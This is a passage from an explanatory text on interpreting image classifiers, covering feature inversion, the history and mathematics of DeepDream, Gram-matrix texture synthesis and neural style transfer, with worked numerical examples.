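In a 2016 follow-up, Dosovitskiy and Brox added a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, and trained the inverter to produce images the discriminator would classify as real. This replaced the blur with sharp, natural-looking texture, even in pictures made from class probabilities. But where the activations don't determine a detail, this training favors a realistic guess, and viewers can no longer use blur to identify the guesses.

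Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, reconstructed images without learning from other photographs. They kept the original objective but generated the image with an untrained convolutional network, and searched over that network's weights instead of the pixels. Such a network can produce noise if the search runs long enough, but it produces natural-looking images much sooner. In their comparison on AlexNet, the results looked in many ways at least as natural as the trained inverter's, and their colours could not have come from other photographs.

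In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to a network's activations and then inverted them using this prior. In the lower and middle layers of VGG-19, they could still recover the photograph accurately when the noisy activations had a correlation of only 0.3 with the originals. These layers evidently store the same information many times over.

### Information that is present but unused

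Inversion works well for comparing what information different networks keep about an image. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025), Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues trained inverters for SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image networks with the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with text, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as captioning and predicting hidden parts of an image. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals.

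A detail missing from a reconstruction is weaker evidence about what the activations contain than a detail that reappears, as the lost and recovered colours in AlexNet show. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) likewise note in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* that an inverter for newer networks may not learn to extract everything its input contains.

Even a perfect reconstruction doesn't show whether the network uses the information it has kept. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers, i, j and k, and its middle layer computes i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies i + j + k. Anyone can read i + j and k from the middle layer without error, but overwriting either value there would not change the output.

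The information easiest to recover from a network's activations need not be what drives its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer that counts black shapes. They copied activations from an image with two shapes into the network while it was processing an image with one. They also trained a simple classifier to read the count from the activations at a shape's position. In the final layers, the classifier was more than 90% accurate, yet copying those activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the classifier did poorly, but copying the activations of a shape that was in both images changed the answer from one to two. The study used a single network and very simple images.

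Testing whether a network uses a property requires changing that property in the input and observing the output. The evidence that colour matters for the apple comes from AlexNet's predictions for the red, green and blue versions. The colours in the reconstructions could not have established this.

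## DeepDream: amplifying what a layer detects

Like inversion, DeepDream starts from the activations that a photograph produces in one layer, but it changes the photograph to make those activations larger. A pattern that the layer detected only faintly can then become easy to see.

### From a night's experiment to released code

Alexander Mordvintsev, a Google engineer in Zurich, devised the method in May 2015. Miller writes in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev's job was to keep spam and pornography out of search results, and that he studied neural networks in the time Google allowed its engineers for other projects. He had been generating images with AlexNet since January, according to Kate Vass Galerie's *COLLECTOR’S CHOICE* (2025).

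On the night of 18 May he woke up and began to program. Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, quotes his explanation that he was attempting super-resolution, which means adding plausible detail to a real image. The network did add details, but "not the ones I expected". In Miller's account, the first photograph showed a cat and a beagle, and Mordvintsev used only the part with the cat. The result had two pairs of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. He posted several such pictures on an internal Google site, where they spread quickly. (Bailey reproduces one dated 16 May, so the work may have begun slightly earlier than the story suggests.)

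One picture leaked to Reddit before anyone outside Google knew how it was made. On 18 June Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka explained the method in their post on "Inceptionism", named after Google's Inception network. They released the code on 1 July. Users could supply their own photograph, choose the layer and the number of iterations, or plug in a different network (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, *DeepDream*, 2015). The repository, Google's *deepdream*, has been read-only since December 2023.

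Erhan and colleagues in 2009 and Simonyan and colleagues in 2013 had already kept the connections fixed and let the image change, which Miller describes as Mordvintsev's great idea. DeepDream's objective differs from theirs because the user names a whole layer instead of a unit or a class, and the photograph determines which units in that layer the ascent strengthens.

### Why strong activations get stronger

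The released notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses a version of Inception called GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet. (Caffe is the software library that runs it.) The default layer is inception_4c/output, in the middle of the network. The program changes the image to maximise the L2 norm of this layer's activations. Maximising half the squared norm leads in the same direction and makes the formula simpler:

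E(x) = ½ Σ a_k(x)²

Here a_k(x) is the activation of unit k for image x, and the sum runs over every position in every feature map of the layer. If a_k rises slightly, E rises a_k times as much. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is therefore

∂E/∂x = Σ a_k · ∂a_k/∂x

Each unit's gradient is weighted by its activation, so a unit with an activation of 4 gets four times the weight of a unit with an activation of 1, and a unit with an activation of 0 contributes nothing. One line of code does this by copying the layer's activations into the gradient that backpropagation starts from.

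Suppose a layer has two units connected to the same two pixels. Unit A is the bright-to-dark edge detector from earlier, max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), and unit B detects dark-to-bright edges, max(0, 2x₂ − x₁). The image (0.6, 0.5) gives A an activation of 0.7 and B an activation of 0.4. The gradient is 0.7 × (2, −1) + 0.4 × (−1, 2) = (1.0, 0.1), so a step of 0.1 moves the image to (0.70, 0.51). This raises A to 0.89 and lowers B to 0.32. After two more steps, A is 1.61 and B is 0, and further steps take the image to (1, 0), a full bright-to-dark edge. If we start from (0.5, 0.6) instead, the image ends at the opposite edge, (0, 1).

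Mordvintsev and colleagues illustrate the same feedback with a cloud that looks a little like a bird. The first step makes the cloud more bird-like, which raises the activations of the units that respond to birds, and those activations then count for more in the next step. The caricatures of Mahendran and Vedaldi lack this feedback because their weighting comes from the original photograph and stays fixed.

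Squaring the activations also matters. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a tutorial for Google's neural network library, maximises the mean activation instead, so every active unit counts equally. Starting from (0.6, 0.5), this brightens both pixels at the same rate and ends at (1, 1), a plain white patch that activates A and B equally. Maximising the mean in a full network also gives dream-like pictures, but a comparison between pictures from the two programs would need to allow for their different objectives.

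### Jitter and octaves

The notebook's basic step has four parts:

1. Shift the image by a random number of pixels, up to 32 in each direction. Pixels that leave at one edge come back at the opposite edge.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer, and calculate the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels.
3. Divide the gradient by its average absolute value, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image.
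4. Undo the shift, and clip any colour value that has gone outside the range from 0 to 255.

Because of the division in the third part, each step changes a colour value by 1.5 levels on average, whichever layer the user chooses. The program takes 40 steps in all, so the average change is at most about 60 levels, far more than in the adversarial "ostriches".

The random shift is called jitter, and the notebook recommends it only as a trick for getting good images. It probably helps because the gradient's checkerboard pattern, mentioned earlier, follows the network's grid and would otherwise fall on the same pixels at every step and build up. Jitter moves the checkerboard to different pixels each time, so it mostly cancels out, while a pattern such as an eye, which activates its units in many positions, keeps getting stronger.

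*DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a notebook that izgzhen posted in 2018, reproduces DeepDream in the newer library and uses jitter for a second purpose. To save memory, the notebook cuts large images into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and calculates the gradient for each tile separately. Shifting the image prevents visible seams between the tiles.

The program spreads the 40 steps over four image sizes, or octaves, with ten steps at each. It makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the last, and begins with the smallest. After ten steps it subtracts the small photograph from the result, leaving only the detail that the ascent added. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph and takes another ten steps. The photograph stays sharp because the program enlarges only the added detail.

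This matters because a unit responds to a patch with a fixed number of pixels, and that patch covers a larger part of a small image. The notebook's example photograph, a cloudy sky, measures 1,024 by 575 pixels. For a pattern 100 pixels wide, the octaves work out as follows:

| Octave | Image size (approximate) | Share of the image's width that the pattern covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 373 × 210 | 27% |
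| 2 | 522 × 294 | 19% |
| 3 | 731 × 411 | 14% |
| 4 | 1,024 × 575 | 10% |

A dog's head that is 100 pixels wide in the first octave will be about 275 pixels wide in the finished picture. The three later octaves can each add smaller patterns inside it, which is how eyes come to appear in fur. *Feature Visualization II* explains that this happens because the network learned its filters at one resolution, so they add relatively smaller details to a larger image. GoogLeNet's training images measured 224 by 224 pixels.

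With a single image size, TensorFlow's tutorial produced a noisy picture in which all the patterns seemed to have the same scale. Repeating the ascent at several sizes, or octaves, reduced the noise and gave the patterns more varied scales. Detail added at a small octave becomes smooth when enlarged, so octaves also act as a mild image prior. However, when izgzhen's notebook uses them to visualise one channel, the images still consist mostly of fine detail. The notebook then splits the gradient into bands from coarse to fine and gives each band the same strength, which produces smoother pictures. DeepDream's released code relies on jitter, octaves and the photograph, without this correction or an explicit penalty for unnatural images.

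### Strokes, animals and buildings

Mordvintsev and colleagues applied the method to different layers. Lower layers covered a photograph of antelopes with strokes and simple ornament. In a similar example from the notebook, a lower layer of GoogLeNet strengthens the edges and textures of the cloudy sky and makes it look like an impressionist painting. Higher layers filled clouds with animal parts, often in combinations that the team gave names such as "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird".

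This fits the usual account of early and late layers. But part of the difference would appear even in an untrained network, because a unit in a low layer receives input from only a small patch of the image. It can't produce a whole dog, however strongly it responds. Training must be the reason the higher layers produce snouts and not some other large pattern.

The starting photograph also influenced the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. An objective that weights each unit by its current activation should produce this effect, because a horizon and the base of a tower probably activate some of the same units.

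The notebook zooms in on each finished picture by about 5%, feeds it back into the program, and repeats this for 100 frames. After a while the original photograph no longer matters, and one can even start from random noise. Some patterns turn up more often than others, which the notebook compares to basins of attraction. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end. In the two-unit example, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3) are in the same basin because both end at (1, 0).

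The dreams generated from noise in the original post came from a GoogLeNet trained on Places, an MIT dataset of scenes. They show arches, towers and other architecture. Mordvintsev told Bailey that networks trained on Places tend to bring out buildings and landscapes, while ImageNet networks bring out dogs and birds. Since the network design and the program can stay the same, this difference is good evidence that the training data determine the subject of a dream.

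The artist Mario Klingemann found the same with a network he trained on album covers. "Skull" was one of its categories, and DeepDream tended to turn any face into a skull. He also switched off selected activations and got what he described as very interesting textures.

### Why so many dogs

Pictures made with the default network contain so many dogs that people gave the creatures names such as "puppyslugs". The first explanation is that the training set contained many dogs. For the 2012 ImageNet challenge, Russakovsky and colleagues replaced 90 of the 1,000 categories with dog breeds, to test whether algorithms could tell very similar objects apart. This brought the total to 120 breeds, so about 30 must have been on the list already. That year's challenge also included a separate contest, which ImageNet (2012) announced as "fine-grained classification on 120 dog sub-classes". By July 2015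 Rhizome, an arts organisation, had traced DeepDream's dogs to this contest, but GoogLeNet was trained on the main list of 1,000 categories.

Miller gives the number of breeds as 118. The difference may depend on whether one counts wild dogs such as the dingo, which is also on the list. Either way, dogs make up about 12% of the categories and, because most categories are nearly the same size, about 12% of the photographs.

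Hawranke and Scherffig, in *Hallucinating canines*, add that five of the ten categories with the most images are dogs, with the Yorkshire terrier first. This can't explain much, because no category has more than 1,300 training images and the average is 1,281, so even the largest is only about 1.5% above average. Dogs stand out because they have so many categories.

Frequency alone doesn't explain which other things appear. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* points out that ImageNet also has many categories of household objects, yet these seldom appear in dreams. It suggests this is because the objects have too little in common. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a football, a saxophone and an umbrella share hardly any parts. A unit that responds to eyes helps to recognise hundreds of categories, and it can also respond to any dark spot in a photograph of something else. This would explain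 why dreams contain so many eyes and faces.

A third explanation is that the training labels distinguish between dog breeds. A network that has to separate a Yorkshire terrier from similar breeds needs more detailed information about dogs than one that only has to recognise a dog. Hawranke and Scherffig argue that networks developed specialised "dog neurons" to do this, and show one from layer 4c, the default layer in the DeepDream code. But a single example can't show how much of the layer responds to dogs. One could test the explanation by training a second network on the same photographs with all the breeds merged into one category. If dogs still dominated its DeepDream images, their frequency or their shared parts would be the better explanation.

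Rhizome quotes a team from the 2012 contest that relied on dogs' heads because dogs' bodies vary so much in shape. The team described its own detector, which searched specifically for eyes and noses, so the remark is only indirect evidence about GoogLeNet. Still, heads may well be useful to any classifier for the same reason.

People, by contrast, rarely appear. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* counts only three categories of person, one of them "scuba diver", though people appear in many photographs with other labels. Their absence from most dreams suggests that what a network learns depends on the labels as well as the content of the photographs. Exceptions include the arms that appeared with the dumbbells in a class image from the same Google post.

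The network in izgzhen's notebook has the same design as the original but separately trained weights, and it also turns a mountain landscape into animals. The dogs are therefore at least not an accident of one training run.

### What a dream reveals about a layer

Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the technique gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract a layer's features are. This seems right when comparing pictures made with only one thing changed, but a single picture is much harder to interpret. If two pictures use the same photograph and settings but different layers, the difference between them must come from the layers. Similarly, if only the training set changes, the difference must come from training.

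Because the objective adds up every unit in the layer, a dream doesn't show which units produced it. A pig-snail might come from one unit that responds to both animals, from separate units for pigs and snails, or from a dozen units for curves and skin, and it would look the same in each case. In izgzhen's notebook, maximising the sum of two channels often gave a mixture of their patterns, and a whole layer has hundreds of channels. Separating the units' contributions requires images for single units, which became the next line of research.

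Some units also stay hidden because of the starting photograph. A unit with an activation of 0 contributes nothing to the gradient, so its pattern will appear only if changes driven by other units happen to activate it. A layer may have many units that respond to cars even if the dream contains no cars. The patterns of active units can also be missing from the finished dream, which makes it a poor record of what the layer detected in the original photograph. For the image (0.6, 0.5), unit B's activation was more than half of A's, but the finished dream shows only A's edge.

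It also exaggerates what it does show. Miller writes that the machine seems to have seen spiders in the background of the first cat picture where people had not. But 40 steps of feedback can turn a very weak response into a detailed spider. Dividing the gradient by its average size adds to the exaggeration, because a photograph with faint activations then changes as much as one with strong ones. To find out whether the network detected spiders in the original, one would have to measure the original's activations and compare them with those for real spiders. The network might still have labelled the photograph "cat" with high confidence.

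Dreams made from random noise reflect the DeepDream procedure as well as the network, although Mordvintsev and colleagues describe them as "purely the result of the neural network". Starting from noise removes the influence of the photograph, but the octaves, jitter and repeated zooming still shape the image, as does the squared objective, which favours a few strong responses over many weak ones. The common patterns in such dreams are therefore those that grow fastest under this procedure, and they may not be the ones that matter most when the network classifies a photograph.

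Mordvintsev told Bailey that after three years of research he could not say he understood how it worked.

Users have some control over the mixture. The first version of *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* always used the squared norm, but a later version also accepts a second image, the guide. For each position in the photograph, the program multiplies the layer's activations channel by channel with those at every position in the guide, adds up the products and picks the guide position with the highest total. It then strengthens the photograph's activations in proportion to the guide's activations at that position.

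Suppose a position in the photograph has activations of 3, 0 and 1 in three channels, and two positions in the guide have activations of (0, 5, 0) and (2, 1, 0). Their dot products with the photograph's activations are 0 and 6, so the program picks (2, 1, 0) and pushes the first channel twice as hard as the second. The ordinary objective would have given the second channel no weight, because its activation in the photograph was 0. The notebook uses a picture of flowers as the guide to change the style of the cloud dream without training a new network.

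## Texture synthesis and neural style transfer

With a guide image, DeepDream searches the guide for the best match to each position in the photograph. Neural style transfer instead summarizes the whole style image in tables of numbers called Gram matrices, then changes the pixels of a new picture until its Gram matrices match those of the style image. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced this method in May, the same month as Mordvintsev's first DeepDream images. The paper used it to synthesize visual textures, which are patterns that look much the same wherever one samples them.

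### From pixel statistics to the Gram matrix

In 1962 Béla Julesz, who studied human vision, conjectured that people see two images as the same texture if certain statistics of their pixels match. His statistics were joint histograms, which count how often pixels at fixed distances from each other have particular combinations of values. If the conjecture holds, one could make a new sample of a texture by measuring the statistics of one image and then searching for a different image with the same values.

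Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, presented a working method for synthesizing textures from statistics. They used wavelets, filters that respond to small wave patterns of various sizes and orientations, and computed statistics on pairs of neighbouring responses. Their program then adjusted a random image to match each statistic in turn. Gatys and colleagues thought this method was probably the best model of its kind, but it still could not reproduce the full range of natural textures.

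In place of the wavelets, Gatys and colleagues used the feature maps of VGG-19, and in place of a carefully chosen list of statistics they used only one kind. Suppose a layer has N feature maps with M positions each, and F_ik is the activation of map i at position k. The entry of the Gram matrix for maps i and j is

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk

Each entry of the Gram matrix is the sum of the products of two feature maps at each position. Suppose a layer has the maps (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The first map with itself gives 1 + 4 + 0 = 5, the two maps together give 0 + 2 + 0 = 2, and the second map with itself gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Moving the last position to the front in both maps gives (0, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1), and the entries are still 5, 2 and 2.

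Rearranging the values in only one map does change the joint entry, which is 1 instead of 2 for the maps (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1). If one map responds to orange and the other to stripes, the joint entry is large for orange stripes and small for an orange wall beside a striped curtain. The matrix thus records how strongly each feature occurs and which features occur together, but not where they occur.

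To make a texture, Gatys and colleagues start from random pixels and use gradient descent to reduce the mismatch between the Gram matrix G of the example and the matrix Ĝ of the new image. One layer contributes

E = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)²

and the total loss adds up the contributions of several layers. It contains no image prior. Matching the early layers probably does the same job, because the fine-grained noise that spoils class images would give the wrong statistics there.

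### What the textures showed

Textures generated from only the first layer had little structure and were close to noise. As Gatys and colleagues added layers, the program reproduced larger and larger structures. When they used all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer, they judged the textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, and further layers brought no improvement. When they used an ordinary photograph from ImageNet, the result kept small regions intact but scrambled their arrangement, and the intact regions grew with the number of layers.

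Each activation in VGG-19's first layer depends on a patch of the image 3 pixels wide, and each activation at the fourth pooling layer depends on a patch 124 pixels wide. The Gram matrix does not record where a patch lies, but the activations still depend on how the pixels within the patch are arranged.

One source image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box appeared in about the same place in the new textures. Since the Gram matrix stores no positions, the activations must have contained some information about position. Gatys and colleagues found feature maps that were active only along the edges of the image, perhaps because VGG-19 surrounds its input with zeros. The method also failed on some very regular patterns, such as brick walls.

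A matrix for N maps has N(N + 1)/2 distinct entries, because the entry for maps i and j equals the one for j and i. The matrices for all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer have about 852,000 distinct entries in total. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so matching all those entries might simply copy the example. Gatys and colleagues got nearly the same quality with about 177,000 entries by using five layers. They then reduced each layer's activations to the 64 combinations that varied most, which still gave good textures with about 10,000 entries, too few to fix every pixel of such an image. Even matching only the average activation of each map, 1,024 numbers in all, produced interesting textures.

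The choice of network mattered as well. With a network very similar to AlexNet, the textures were worse and had a grid over them, which Gatys and colleagues blamed on its larger filters and strides. (ResNets, a later family of classifiers, also do badly, for reasons that come up with adversarially trained networks.)

Gatys and colleagues then tested whether an object can still be identified from Gram matrices. They computed the matrices for the ImageNet training images and trained a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. With matrices from the fifth pooling layer, the classifier reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the full network. Their explanation is that object recognition doesn't depend on position, so the network represents an object's identity in a form that can be read without knowing the object's location.

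An activation in VGG-19's fifth pooling layer can depend on a patch 268 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel images in this test, so the layer's Gram matrix can include information about an object's overall shape. As with inversion, the network may also not use all the information it has kept. The test therefore does not show that VGG-19 needs only small patches of texture to recognise objects.

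### The style transfer algorithm

In August 2015 the same team added a second image. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, combined a photograph of the riverfront in Tübingen with paintings by Turner, van Gogh, Munch, Picasso and Kandinsky. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the photograph through VGG-19 and store its activations P in the layer conv4_2, the second convolutional layer of the fourth block.
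2. Run the painting through the same network and store its Gram matrices for five layers, one from each block.
3. Start from random pixels, run this image through the network and compute the total loss, αL_content + βL_style.
4. Change the pixels by gradient descent to reduce this loss, and repeat from the third step.

The content loss is the squared distance between activations from inversion, here without an image prior:

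L_content = ½ Σ (F_ik − P_ik)²

The style loss is the average of E over the five layers. They cover very different scales:

| Style layer | Feature maps | Distinct Gram entries | Width of the patch behind one activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 64 | 2,080 | 3 pixels |
| conv2_1 | 128 | 8,256 | 10 pixels |
| conv3_1 | 256 | 32,896 | 24 pixels |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 131,328 | 68 pixels |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 131,328 | 156 pixels |

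When Gatys and colleagues used only conv1_1 for style, they transferred only very small local structures. When they used all five style layers, the structures were larger and the picture looked smoother, and they found these results the most appealing.

α and β set the balance between the content loss and the style loss. For the Turner, the van Gogh and the Munch, α was a thousandth of β, and for the Picasso and the Kandinsky a ten-thousandth. The style loss includes a division by 4N²M² that the content loss does not, so a ratio of a thousandth doesn't mean that style counted a thousand times as much. If β is high enough, the result is a texture made from the painting, with hardly any trace of the photograph. Raising α brings back the photograph, but the style no longer matches well.

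### How separable content and style are

Gatys and colleagues say their key finding is that the representations of content and style "are separable", meaning that one can manipulate each independently and still get a meaningful picture. Later in the paper, they write that the two "cannot be completely disentangled", because usually no image matches both targets perfectly.

The conflict is unavoidable because VGG-19 computes conv5_1 from conv4_2 through the layers between them. An image that matched the photograph exactly in conv4_2 would also have the photograph's activations, and therefore its Gram matrix, in conv5_1. The style loss could then reach zero only if the painting had the same Gram matrix there. In practice, the algorithm produces a compromise, and the user decides how much of each mismatch to accept.

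The content and style representations also overlap. A linear classifier can identify most objects from the Gram matrices of a late layer, so "style" in this technical sense includes much of what people would call content. A painting's brushwork and its swirling stars both affect the matrices, and the algorithm cannot treat one as style and the other as subject matter.

Content depends on the classifier. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) restyled a beach scene. The people remained easy to recognise, but the background was warped beyond recognition. In a picture of a cat, the face stayed clear but the body did not. The researchers suggest that their classifier, VGG-16, has features that respond to people and animals because its training images contain them, so the content loss preserves people and animals more than the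 background. If so, a stylised picture gives some indication of what the classifier responds to. But they noticed the pattern in a few examples and did not measure it, and faces may also stay recognisable because people are good at recognising them.

The 2016 conference version, *Image style transfer using convolutional neural networks*, still describes an algorithm that can "separate and recombine" content and style. In *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, Huang and Belongie (2017) call the two "somewhat separable", which fits the evidence better.

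### Gram matrices as a comparison of distributions

None of this explains why a table of products should capture a painter's style. Li, Wang and colleagues gave a mathematical answer in *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017). They treat the activations of all the maps at one position in a layer as a single sample. In the earlier example, the maps (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1) become the three samples (1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 1). The question is then whether the samples from two images have the same distribution.

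Statisticians can test this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two samples are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within one cloud, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them, so it is zero when the two clouds are identical.

Li and colleagues showed that the style loss is a squared MMD. Write f_k for the new image's sample at position k and s_k for the painting's. Multiplying out (G_ij − Ĝ_ij)² gives two squares and a cross term. For the new image, the sum of the squares is

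Σ_ij (Σ_k F_ik F_jk)² = Σ_ij Σ_k Σ_l F_ik F_jk F_il F_jl

The sums can run in any order. If we sum over the maps i and j first, the right-hand side splits into two identical factors, Σ_i F_ik F_il and Σ_j F_jk F_jl. Each of them is the inner product of the samples at positions k and l, so the whole expression equals Σ_k Σ_l (f_k · f_l)². The painting's squares and the cross term work in the same way, and the loss becomes

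E = 1/(4N²M²) · Σ_k Σ_l [(f_k · f_l)² + (s_k · s_l)² − 2(f_k · s_l)²]

This is the squared MMD for the kernel k(x, y) = (x · y)², divided by 4N².

To check this with the example, suppose the painting has the maps above, with Gram entries 5, 2 and 2, and the new image has the maps (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), with entries 3, 2 and 2. Only one entry differs, so the squared differences add up to (5 − 3)² = 4. The squared inner products between samples add up to 37 within the painting, 21 within the new image and 27 between the two images, so the calculation from samples also gives 37 + 21 − 2 × 27 = 4.

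This kernel compares only averages of products, and different distributions can have the same averages. Li and colleagues therefore go a little too far here when they conclude that style transfer aligns the distribution of activations in the new image with that in the painting. If we add two empty positions to the painting, its maps become (1, 2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0, 0), and the entries remain 5, 2 and 2. An image with the maps (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) has the same entries, so the style loss is zero, although the image's first feature is equally strong everywhere and the painting's is concentrated in two places.

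Li and colleagues tested other kernels, including the plain inner product x · y, for which the MMD compares only the average activation of each map, and a Gaussian kernel, which is sensitive to every difference between two distributions. They also tried matching just the mean and standard deviation of each map. All of these produced reasonable stylised pictures, though the results differed somewhat in character. In the upper layers, for instance, the plain inner product gave thick strokes and the squared inner product gave finer textures. Style transfer therefore does not require matching correlations between maps, which agrees with the textures that Gatys and colleagues made from averages alone.

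### From a slow search to a single pass

The original algorithm runs a new search for every picture. Johnson and colleagues trained a second network to turn a photograph into a stylised version in one pass. Training adjusts this network's weights to reduce the same content and style losses, as measured by a fixed VGG-16. Training for a single style took about four hours on one graphics processor. The trained network took 0.015 seconds to process an image of 256 by 256 pixels, compared with 15.86 seconds for 500 steps of the search. Its pictures had about the same total loss as those produced by 50 to 100 steps.

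In *Texture Networks*, Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016) did much the same using a smaller network with only about 65,000 weights. It also receives random noise, so it can produce many different samples of a texture. For some paintings, its stylised pictures were as good as those produced by the search, but for others they were less impressive.

Huang and Belongie removed the limit of one style per network. They run the photograph and the painting through the first layers of VGG-19, and then adjust each of the photograph's feature maps x to have the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's map y:

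AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x))/σ(x) + μ(y)

Adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN) shifts and scales the activations in a photograph's feature map, x, to match the mean and spread of those in a painting's, y. If x is (1, 2, 0) and y is (5, 1, 3), the means are 1 and 3, and y varies twice as much as x, so the result is (3, 5, 1). The highest activation is still at the second position, as it was in the photograph. A trained decoder turns the adjusted maps back into an image. The whole procedure took 0.027 seconds with a painting it had never processed before. Researchers later used this method to restyle all of ImageNet to test whether classifiers rely on texture.

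An experiment by Huang and Belongie also helps show what these means and deviations represent. Earlier single-style networks had worked much better when they normalised each feature map of each image separately, and the usual explanation was that this removed differences in contrast. Huang and Belongie trained such networks on images that all had the same contrast, and the advantage remained. When they used images that already shared a style, most of the advantage disappeared. This suggests that the mean and spread of the feature maps represent an image's style more than its contrast.

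The faster methods are less useful for studying a classifier because a given detail may come from the second network, as with the trained inverters.

### Whether the filters have to be learned

Gatys and colleagues thought style transfer revealed something about how networks learn to recognise objects. A network has to ignore changes in appearance that leave an object the same, and representing content separately from appearance would help it do that. Their texture experiments seemed to support this, because synthesis failed when they gave VGG-19 random weights, and they concluded that learned filters were crucial.

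In 2016 two other teams succeeded with random weights. Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, a team that included Gatys and Bethge, used a network with a single layer. He and colleagues, whose random networks also gave better inversions than trained ones, kept the VGG-19 design. The conditions differed in several ways:

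| Study | Network | Weights | Scaling of the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatys and colleagues | VGG-19 | Random | None reported | No recognisable texture |
| Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues | One layer with 1,024 filters, 3 to 55 pixels wide | Random | Multiplied by 10 million | Often as good as trained VGG-19, but less varied |
| He and colleagues | VGG-19 | Random, the best of several draws for each layer | Adjusted for each layer | Almost as good as trained VGG-19 |

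Both teams suspected that the scale of the loss had caused the earlier failure. The Gram matrix contains products of activations and the loss squares them, so activations that are ten times smaller make the loss 10,000 times smaller. A standard optimisation program stops when its progress falls below a fixed threshold, which can happen almost immediately when the loss is tiny. Ustyuzhaninov et al. multiplied the loss and its gradient by 10 million to prevent this early stopping. He et al. measured how strongly each layer's loss affected the pixels and rescaled the layers to have similar influence. The explanation is plausible, but each team also changed other things, so neither result proves that scale alone caused the failure.

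For each layer, He and colleagues drew several sets of random weights, used each to reconstruct a picture of a monkey, and kept the set with the lowest error. The weights were therefore not entirely random, but choosing among a few draws is a very weak form of training compared with learning from 1.3 million labelled photographs, and they report similar results with other reference pictures. Their style transfer was also easier because they took the content from conv2_2 instead of conv4_2. Each activation in conv2_2 depends on a patch only 14 pixels wide, so its output stays close to the pixel values with or without training.

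Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues compared random filters with filters derived from ImageNet patches and with regular wave patterns, all 11 pixels wide. The random filters did as well or better. Using more filters generally helped, and using several sizes helped most. The model with several sizes beat trained VGG-19 on brick walls and grids. On some grids, its textures scored better on VGG-19's own style loss than the textures produced by minimising that loss. The optimisation through the deep network had evidently become stuck, so part of the advantage of a shallow network is that it is easier to optimise.

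Such a program could succeed by copying the example. The largest single-size model has 3,267 filters and therefore about 5.3 million Gram entries, far more than the number of pixel values in an ordinary small picture. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues say that with enough independent statistics, only the original image, perhaps shifted, will match them all. Some of their deeper random networks reproduced the example exactly. Their single-layer textures still differed clearly when started from different noise, but they acknowledge that they had favoured likeness to the example over variety.

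A later version, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues, 2017), concludes that generating good textures does not require depth, pooling or training. This weakens the explanation that Gatys and colleagues gave for style transfer, because if an untrained network can generate good textures, the ability need not come from learning to recognise objects. Training did bring some improvements, such as slightly smoother lines and better textures for regular patterns.

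### Comparisons with human judgement

All these studies judged textures mainly by eye. Gatys and colleagues also suggested that the brain might represent the appearance of an image through similar correlations between neurons. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether grouping textures by their Gram matrices matches how people group them.

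The researchers used 5,640 images that annotators had sorted into 47 classes such as "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". For each of 12 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and several ResNets, they computed each image's Gram matrices at five layers. A clustering program then divided the images into 47 groups according to the distances between their matrices, without access to the class names.

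To compare the groups with the human classes, de Paolis and colleagues calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing an image's group reduces the uncertainty about its class. Groups unrelated to the classes would score 0 bits, and perfect agreement would score about 5.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes (47). Deeper layers generally scored higher, but no network scored above about 2.7 bits. Even at that score, someone who knew an image's group would be about as uncertain of its class as if they were choosing among seven equally likely classes.

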